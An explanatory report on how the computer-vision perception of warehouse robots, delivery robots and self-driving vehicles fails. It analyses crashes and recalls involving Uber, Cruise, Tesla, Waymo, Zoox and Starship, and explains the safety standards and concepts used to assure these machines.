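# Safety of warehouse robots, delivery robots and self-driving vehicles that rely on computer vision: how they fail and how their safety is assured

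## The machines, how they see, and the basic terms of safety

Warehouse robots, delivery robots and self-driving vehicles move near people and rely on computer vision, software that finds objects in images, to avoid collisions. Each has a perception system, the sensors and software that turn raw signals into a description of the machine's surroundings. Part of that software is a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by an engineer. If the description leaves out a person, the machine may drive into them even though its brakes work. Safety assurance means finding out how that could happen, making it less likely, and gathering evidence that the remaining danger is low enough to release the machine.

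### Three kinds of machine

Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). That total covers units deployed since Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, so some may have left service. Hercules, a wheeled robot, carries shelves of goods to workers. It finds its position from markers on the floor, and Amazon says its forward-facing 3D camera distinguishes people from shelves and other robots. Only authorised specialists may enter the floors where Hercules runs, which protects most workers even if the camera fails to detect someone. Proteus, another wheeled robot, moves freely around a site and hauls carts to the loading dock, so the safety of people nearby depends much more on the robot's own sensors. Amazon also uses stationary robot arms. Sparrow picks single items out of containers,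 and Cardinal lifts packages of up to 50 pounds (23 kg) into carts.

Delivery robots work among the public. Serve Robotics, a California company, has 2,000 of them on pavements, including more than 500 in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). A robot that gets stuck can signal a remote pilot for help. Delivery drones from Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, hover above the address and lower the parcel on a line, so they have to avoid wires and branches on the way as well as people below.

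Road vehicles come in two kinds that look alike from the outside. Driver assistance needs a human to supervise it at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name, and had 1.75 million active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (Teslarati, 2026). An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its limits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs 4,000 cars with such a system and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Tesla's assisted fleet is more than 400 times larger than Waymo's, but a human driver is responsible for every car in it.

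The engineering body SAE International divides driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
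| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and brings the car to a safe state unaided | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Tesla's system is at Level 2 and Waymo's is at Level 4. The "safe state" in the table is the minimal risk condition, a stable state that a machine enters when it cannot continue safely, usually by stopping in a suitable place. A Level 4 car must be able to reach this state without a person's help. Serve also describes its pavement robots as Level 4, but the SAE scale covers motor vehicles on roads, and we cannot tell from the label what happens when a robot needs help and no remote pilot answers.

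### From image to braking

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. The pedestrian is 2.5 metres to the side of the car's path and walks towards that path at 1.4 metres per second, so both will reach the same spot in 1.8 seconds. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for everything that must happen before firm braking begins.

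Computer vision starts with an image, which the computer stores as a grid of numbers recording the brightness of each colour at each point. Cameras on self-driving cars typically take 30 to 60 images a second. At 30 images a second, a car travelling at about 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between images.

In the next step, detection, a trained model takes in the grid and returns a list of boxes, each around a region that may contain an object, with a score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold below which the software discards a box. If the pedestrian wears dark clothes and scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 results in a missed detection, a failure to report something that is there. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the pedestrian but also lets through more false detections, reports of things that are not there, and the car may then brake hard for a shadow with traffic close behind. No threshold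 removes both kinds of error unless the scores separate people from everything else perfectly.

Classification gives the box a category, often in the same pass of the model that drew the box. The category matters because later steps attach assumptions to it, such as that a pedestrian can start walking at any moment but a lamp post will stay put. The model can classify a person half hidden behind a large parcel as neither.

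A single image doesn't show how fast something is moving, so the tracking software links boxes from successive images into one moving object. The pedestrian moves less than 5 centimetres between images, which is less than the usual wobble of a box's edges, so the tracker needs several images to make a useful estimate of speed. Waiting for five images takes about 0.17 seconds, during which the vehicle travels about 2.3 metres. If the object's category changes from image to image, a badly designed tracker may start a new object each time and discard the motion it had already measured.

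The prediction software then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. For this pedestrian, the correct forecast is the middle of the lane in 1.8 seconds. If the software forecast that the pedestrian would wait at the kerb, nothing would prompt the car to slow down, even though the detector, classifier and tracker had all worked correctly. To decide whether to brake, planning software compares the forecasts with the car's intended path and chooses a new one, and a control layer turns that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of driving software, describes this sequence of modules and notes that engineers can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the others.

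The drawback is that mistakes accumulate from one module to the next, as *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) points out. Each module also has its own target, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how designers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with good driving. For example, a simple count of missed pedestrians gives the same weight to one on a distant pavement as to one in front of the bumper.

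Warehouse and delivery robots run much the same chain at lower speeds, though some skip steps. A slow robot that stops for anything solid ahead of it does not need to predict how the object will move, or even classify it.

### When one model does everything

Some developers replace the chain with a single trained model that turns camera images into driving actions, an approach called end-to-end driving. The model learns by imitating recorded human driving or by reinforcement, in which it receives rewards for good outcomes. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one such model, which takes an image, some measurements from the car and a high-level command, and returns an action. It has no intermediate step that lists the objects in view.

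This gives safety assessors less to inspect. If a modular car fails to brake for the pedestrian, an engineer can check the log to see whether the detector missed the person or the prediction was wrong. A direct image-to-action model may not produce a detection box, in which case engineers can't count missed detections. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* likewise criticizes these models for offering no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning.

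Many designs fall in between. Developers often train the model to detect objects or estimate depth as well as drive, partly so that people can interpret it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls any system "end-to-end" if its learned parts share the goal of good driving, even if it keeps intermediate steps. Outputs such as detected objects and depth estimates help, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because nothing forces the model's action to depend on them. A model can draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still choose an action that doesn't take the pedestrian into account.

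### What the sensors measure

Cameras measure light. They have fine resolution and are the only common sensor of the four that records colour, so they are the best at telling a person from a post or reading a traffic light. An ordinary single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it. Cameras work poorly in darkness, glare, low sun and fog, or when there are raindrops on the lens.

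Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. Light takes about 167 billionths of a second to reach the pedestrian 25 metres away and come back. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, dirt on the sensor's window blocks them, and very dark surfaces absorb them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also lists interference from other vehicles' lidars.

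Radar uses radio waves in the same way and also measures speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on it, but its resolution is coarse and it shows little about an object's shape. Reflections off metal and walls can produce ghost objects. Radar measures only how fast an object is moving toward or away from the sensor, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road shows almost the same speed as nearby parked cars and signs.

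Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing the echo of a sound too high for people to hear. An object 2 metres away returns the echo in about 12 thousandths of a second. The sensors are cheap and suit parking and other slow manoeuvres, but their range is only a few metres, so they could not detect the pedestrian at 25 metres. Soft clothing can also absorb the sound instead of reflecting it. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) rates their resolution as very low and lists them as unable to classify objects.

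Because these weaknesses differ, many designers combine several sensors, though Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether cameras alone are enough for driving.

### The terms of safety

A machine's **operating conditions** are the places, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for. Road-vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain. Amazon's first Proteus robot worked only in dock areas, but the company intends the next version to go anywhere on a site, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. The operating conditions would then include new aisles, ramps and doorways, which tests at the dock do not cover.

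A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. For a robot like Proteus, one hazard is a loaded cart that keeps rolling towards a worker kneeling in its path.

**Risk** combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* compares a delivery robot from the Estonian company Starship, which weighs 35 kg and travels at 6 km/h at most, with a two-tonne car at 110 km/h. The robot's kinetic energy (½mv²) is about 49 joules and the car's is about 934,000, some 19,000 times as much. The same missed detection therefore tends to do far less damage with the robot than with the car. However, harm can be more likely with the robot because it works close to pedestrians all day, and a fall over a small robot can still break an old person's hip.

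**Functional safety** is protection against harm caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. The main standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as an ageing laser in a lidar. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value, such as missing points where a pedestrian stands. The error can lead to a failure, in which the system no longer does what its makers intended, and the car does not brake. Back-up systems can reduce the risk from faults. For example, because the middle of a street is a bad place for a delivery robot to break down, Starship added a simple back-up computer whose only task is to get the robot to the other side.

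**Safety of the intended functionality** (SOTIF), covered by the standard ISO 21448, is protection against harm when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short. Suppose the pedestrian crosses with the low sun behind them. The camera and computer both work correctly, but the model returns no box because of the glare. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a working system behave dangerously.

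Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both kinds of problem, because both corrupt the output, but they place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental effects under ISO 21448. It is useful to reserve "fault" for the first group because the remedies differ. A self-test may find a dead sensor, which a mechanic can replace, while low sun calls for another kind of sensor, better training data or a ban on driving in those conditions. The two kinds of problem can also combine. For example, a cracked lens may do little harm at noon but scatter the evening sun across the whole image.

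Systems that rely on trained models have to address SOTIF because a model can cause a hazard without any fault. *What ISO/PAS 8800 Means for AI Safety in Autonomous Industrial Vehicles*, an article by the computer vision company Visage Technologies, gives the example of a self-driving wheel loader that mistakes a pile of building material for part of the ground because its training data held no similar piles. An engineer could search the program and find no defect, because the model computed exactly what its training had made it compute. Adding a second copy of the equipment, the usual protection against faults, doesn't help either, because two healthy computers that run the same model on the same image will both miss the pile.

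A good average score can hide such a gap. Suppose a detector finds 98% of the 10,000 people in a test set, and 100 of those people are crouching. The detector misses 200 people, so it could miss every crouching person and still score 98%. It would be dangerous from its first day in a warehouse where staff kneel to pick things off the floor, even with every part working.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the dock robot, the top claim might be that the robot will not injure a worker in the dock area. Supporting claims would be that it detects people in every posture they adopt there, including kneeling, that it stops in time, and that it halts if a sensor breaks. Test results or analysis would support each of these claims.

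## How perception errors cause crashes on the road

A perception error injures someone only if the planning software acts on the wrong description of the scene, or fails to act because of it, and any back-up, such as a human supervisor or a second braking system, also fails. Investigators use the vehicle's logs to try to reconstruct what the sensors received, how the software interpreted it, how the vehicle moved and who was hurt.

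They also try to separate perception errors from planning errors, because the two need different repairs. One test is to ask what the vehicle would have done if the planner had received a correct description of the scene. If it would have avoided the crash, the error was in perception; otherwise it was in planning. A developer can run this test by correcting the description in the log and replaying it. People outside the company usually can't, and the recall reports that companies file with regulators sometimes leave the cause blank.

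### Unstable classification

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving SUV that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. Uber's software was modular, so the NTSB could trace the error from one step to the next.

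| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave Herzberg | Forecast and action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
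| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane, too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, which at 44 mph (71 km/h) left ample room to stop. But the software kept changing its label for her, and each time it did, the tracker discarded the positions it had recorded. Without them, the software had no speed for her and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the tracker to calculate a speed, the prediction was still wrong, because the software assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's designers had made no provision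 for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software placed Herzberg partly in the car's path 3.7 seconds after the lidar first detected her. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 5 metres in that time, more than the width of a lane. A tracker that connected her successive lidar positions, regardless of how the software classified her, could have shown something moving sideways towards the car.

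The crash began with a perception error, followed by a planning error. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, the software had placed a bicycle in the car's lane. That was enough information to brake, yet the car did not brake for another second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called action suppression, because false alarms had been making the car brake hard. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 27 km/h and the energy of the impact by about four fifths. Even after the delay, the design did not call for full braking. If the permitted maximum could no longer prevent a collision, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

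Two back-ups also failed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up too late. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the tracker so that an object keeps its history when its label changes, and removed the delay.

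### A wrong picture after a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, but it hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

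Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent found that the software had registered a side impact, although the car had hit her with its front and run over her. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane and stop at the edge of the road after a side impact. One of its side cameras captured her legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track her correctly. The car stopped because of abnormal wheel readings.

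Pulling over is a minimal risk condition and is normally better than stopping in a live lane, but it is only safe if nobody is under the car or against it. The Cruise car would presumably have stayed where it was if it had classified the collision correctly, which makes this a perception error. The design made it worse by letting the car drive on after a collision based on one doubtful classification. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

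### Undetected blindness

In Tempe and San Francisco the sensors delivered usable data. In glare, fog or dust they may not, and an empty list of detected objects can then mean either that the road is empty or that the camera is blinded. Designers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the perception system can still be trusted. The monitor can also miss failures or raise false alarms.

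Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. When the company began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced what it calls a degradation detection system, meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the system was missing such conditions.

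NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes. One person died, in a crash in November 2023, and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

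A late alert is little better than none. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is approaching a stationary vehicle in haze. Braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared takes 55 metres, and the car travels another 42 metres if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to understand the situation and press the pedal. The alert therefore has to come at least 97 metres from the stationary vehicle, which is 3.5 seconds away at that speed. If the alert comes only one second away, at 28 metres, the car hits the vehicle before the driver has touched the brake.

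Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. It would apparently not have changed the other six. In April 2025 Tesla also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it did not know which cars had this technique. Even if the technique works as described, it would not necessarily help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

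The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The investigation also started from crashes, so it does not show how often the monitor gave a timely warning. Nine cases among about 2.4 million equipped vehicles cannot show how risky FSD is in fog compared with a human driver.

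NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, in which it examines a suspected defect in depth and may then seek a recall. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. The agency also asks Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections.

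Drivers' expectations can also contribute to crashes. In its letter, NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. It asks Tesla to justify public claims, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous. But drivers can supervise effectively only if they can tell when to intervene, and a driver who sees the road well enough through the windscreen may have no sign that the cameras cannot. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer.

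Robotaxis can make the same kind of error. On 20 June 2026 an empty vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox reported in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and all those in use had new software by 15 July.

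Zoox's vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they still needed to recognise the smoke. The company left the cause field on the form blank. It called its remedy an improvement to "detecting and responding", which could mean that the software missed the smoke, detected it but treated it as harmless, or some of each. *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the head of NHTSA has described robotaxis' failures at emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency". The term comes from the standard on safety of the intended functionality, and it fits a vehicle that had no broken part.

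### Losing track of what is hidden

Objects constantly disappear behind other objects. Tracking software commonly keeps a hidden object in its description of the scene for a while, assumes that it continues its last known motion, and deletes it if no sensor detects it again. If the software deletes objects too soon, the planner won't account for a pedestrian who is still behind a van, but if it keeps every object, the car will wait for people who have left.

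On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi collided with another vehicle at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, which cites Waymo's recall filing, the robotaxi recognised the signal to stop and halted before the line. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection ahead looked clear, the robotaxi drove on, although the officer had not waved it through, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

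Waymo found that its software did not fully maintain a traffic director's instruction while that person was temporarily hidden. This was a perception error if the perception system is supposed to keep reporting the order to stop, or a planning error if the planner is supposed to remember orders it has already received. The published accounts do not include this detail. The remedy could go in either part of the software, but it needs a rule that a stop order stays in force until someone cancels it, and a way for the car to recognise that the officer has gone for good.

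The company identified no other collision from this cause, but the recall covered its whole driverless fleet, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts at 4,488 vehicles. The fleet drove without a fix for about four months after the crash. The new software began to go out in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and Waymo completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

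In a related incident a year earlier, in May 2025, an electric-scooter rider collided with a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move again, then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox recalled its software because a vehicle could move off after losing track of a person lying next to it, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* records that all affected vehicles in use on public roads had the update by 21 May 2025. The Cruise car's mistake was similar. A person lying against a vehicle may be below its sensors' view, and looks little like the people in most training data, who are usually standing or walking.

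### Correct detection, wrong response

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The weather was extreme, and no one was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down was not enough, because driving into deep water can make a car float or lose its grip.

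This looks like a planning error, because the software had found the hazard and the car still drove into it, but "potentially untraversable" does not make clear how sure the system was. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of water without measuring its depth. Stopping on a fast road without good cause can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it.

A simple calculation shows what the planner has to weigh. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, F the harm of driving into deep water, and S the harm of stopping when the water is shallow. Stopping is better when

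p × F > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (S + F).

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If it is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. A car may drive into deep water because its perception system put the probability too low, because its planner gave the wrong weights to the two outcomes, or because its planner had no rule for stopping. Waymo left the cause blank on the recall form, so outsiders cannot tell which it was. Its later recall over freeway construction zones is just as hard to classify, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes it to wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

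As a first remedy, Waymo restricted its fleet's operating conditions on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. The restriction applied to all 3,791 vehicles under recall. This was sensible, but it left the software's behaviour unchanged, and it protects the cars only as far as the company can predict where water will collect. In its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said the permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

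### False detections and needless braking

A vehicle that brakes when it shouldn't can also hurt people, most often those behind it. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox after two rear-end collisions in which Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists were injured (Claims Journal, 2025). The agency also obtained data from Zoox on hard braking by its vehicles, which the company identified using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration (NHTSA, *PE24015 Close Resume*).

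How hard the vehicle brakes matters as much as whether it brakes. For example, suppose a motorcycle is 10 metres behind a robotaxi and both are travelling at 40 km/h. The rider reacts after 1.2 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the rider needs a gap of about 15 metres to avoid a collision, so the motorcycle hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the rider needs a little over 4 metres and avoids it.

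Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025 because of how it braked in two situations. In the first, the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Claims Journal quotes Zoox's explanation that the software "may have reacted overcautiously". In the second, a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching quickly from behind, and The Brake Report's *Zoox Recalls ADS Software for Braking Issue* says the software misjudged the rider's approach. The hard braking made a collision with that rider more likely. In both situations, then, the vehicles correctly detected real people but overestimated the danger, which is closer to an error of prediction or planning than to a false detection. According to NHTSA, the fleet had the corrected software by 7 November 2024, four months before the recall.

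False detections, in which a car detects something that is not there, appear in workplace injury records. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises an analysis by the news site TechCrunch of data that employers submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Test drivers had whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres in 2024 and 2025, and in some cases the cars had braked for debris that was not there. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

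These records cover injuries that happen without a collision, which crash statistics would miss. But an employer's injury report describes what happened to the worker and may not include what the software had detected, so an unexplained stop could have come from a false detection, a bad forecast or a reasonable reaction to something the driver did not see. The 11 injuries also cannot be converted to a rate without the number of miles the test drivers covered.

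Reducing false alarms can also lead to missed hazards. Uber added a one-second delay to prevent needless braking, and the delay took away the last second in which the car could have slowed for Herzberg. When a developer reports less false braking, an assessor should ask how missed detections changed over the same period, as NHTSA has asked Tesla.

| Error | Trigger | Consequence | Case | Perception or planning? |
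|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk | Motion history lost, forecasts wrong, braking too late; one death | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Both |
| Wrong picture after a collision | Person under the car | Car pulled over and dragged her; serious injuries | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Perception, made worse by the rule for pulling over |
| Undetected blindness | Glare, fog or dust | Vehicles ahead missed, alerts late or absent; nine crashes, one death | Tesla FSD, investigation EA26002 | Perception and its runtime monitor |
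| Undetected blindness | Heavy smoke | Vehicle entered a fire scene; no injuries | Zoox, June 2026 | Cause not stated |
| Losing track of what is hidden | Traffic blocked the view of a police officer | Car left its stop and hit another vehicle | Waymo, May 2026 | Component not stated |
| Correct detection, wrong response | Flooded lane on a fast road | Car slowed but drove into the water; no injuries | Waymo, April 2026 | Probably planning; cause not stated |
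| Overreaction to a real object | Cyclist near a crosswalk, or a rider approaching from behind | Hard braking and a higher risk of rear-end collisions | Zoox, recall of March 2025 | Probably prediction or planning |
| False detection | Debris that was not there | Hard braking | Robotaxi test vehicles, 2024–2025 | Perception |

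## How delivery robots and drones cause harm

Delivery robots and drones make many of the same perception errors as cars, but they injure people in different ways. A pavement robot has too little energy to crush anyone, but it can injure people by knocking them over, making a heavier vehicle brake, or blocking their path. Drones are also light, but they fly tens of metres above the ground and can fall.

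### What differs from cars

Designers of delivery robots rely on the robots stopping when a situation is unclear. This is almost always a good response on a pavement, but on a road crossing it leaves the robot standing in front of traffic. Starship's robots move at walking pace and can stop in less than a metre. Avride, which makes robots that deliver for Uber Eats, says in Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE* that its robots usually stop and wait when someone approaches or interferes with them.

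The robots are also low to the ground. Estonia limits them to 1 metre in height and 50 kg in weight, according to *Estonia is 1st in the EU to let delivery bots on sidewalks*. A parked car hides approaching traffic from a robot of that height, while a standing adult could see over the bonnet. The robot's cameras also look up at traffic signals, so lit signs and windows are more likely to be in the background. Drivers have trouble seeing something so small.

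Road lanes help software predict where vehicles will go, because most vehicles follow them. Pavements have no lanes, and people there stop, turn round and step sideways without warning. Pedestrians can't easily predict the robot's movements either.

Most of the danger from traffic is at crossings, where a slow robot has to judge vehicles that are still far away. In 2017, Starship's head of testing called intersections the main concern because the robots could not detect where cars may turn right on a red light (The Guardian Nigeria, *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks*). That year a Starship robot and a car collided on a Tallinn crossing, without injuries. The robot had detected the car but drove on because it had a green light and right of way, according to a company manager (Delfi, *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*). In April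 2020 another robot in the city waited at the kerb while a bus turned in front of it, then set off and hit the bus's wheel when about a third of the bus had passed, according to the driver (Rus.Postimees, *Невозможное возможно?*).

Remote staff offer limited protection. Starship has several thousand robots, and its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that constant monitoring is neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. Staff connect to a robot when there is a safety concern or an incident. This helps when a robot is stuck in snow but does little when it has misread a signal, because the software detects no problem and does not request help.

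### The Tallinn collision

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, in the dark and in rush-hour traffic, a Starship robot working for the Estonian delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn on a red light. The driver of an approaching city bus braked sharply but hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to the city transport company, Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT) (ERR News, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Some passengers were thrown from their seats, and TLT gave no details of the injuries (Infobae, *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús*, 2026).

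The braking hurt these people, not the robot's impact. A passenger who is not holding on can fall even when a city bus brakes at well below full force. According to ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, TLT board member Andrei Novikov judged from the video that the driver had not braked as hard as possible, and that harder braking would have done much more damage. He also doubted that the driver could have told at once whether the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist. A driver who was certain it was a robot might have braked more gently and accepted the impact, but nobody can expect a driver to make that judgement within a second in the dark.

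Starship blamed the way the robot read the signals. According to El Cronista, Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which would have made them harder to identify. All three are triggering conditions. Mixing up two signals is more dangerous than failing to find one. A robot that finds no signal can wait, but one that picks the wrong lamp may detect a real green light and give it a high confidence score.

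In the English version of the El Cronista story, Aaviksoo also says that the robot's light sensor did not work properly. In the Spanish version, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, the robot's light sensitivity failed. A broken sensor would be a fault in one robot, while poor light sensitivity would affect every robot of that design. Aaviksoo told ERR News that the improvements would be mainly to software, which fits poor light sensitivity better than a broken sensor.

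The misread signal does not explain why the robot drove in front of a bus. Aaviksoo said the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching it, yet TLT's video shows it crossing in front of the moving bus without stopping. The bus may have been out of view when the robot set off, the cameras may have missed it, or the software may have detected it and relied on the light it had misread as green, as in 2017. Estonia's Transport Administration says a robot must make sure a crossing is safe and give way where required. A check for traffic that did not depend on the signal could have prevented the collision.

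TLT and Starship also disagree about what happened next. TLT said that the robot left before the police arrived, which may be an offence. Aaviksoo said that the robot contacted the support team, whose task was to move it off the road, then waited at the kerb for about 10 minutes. The team saw the bus leave and detected no police or rescue vehicles. Both accounts could be true, because TLT confirms that the bus continued its route after the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and nobody said yes. TLT filed a police report afterwards, and a passenger later complained of a health problem.

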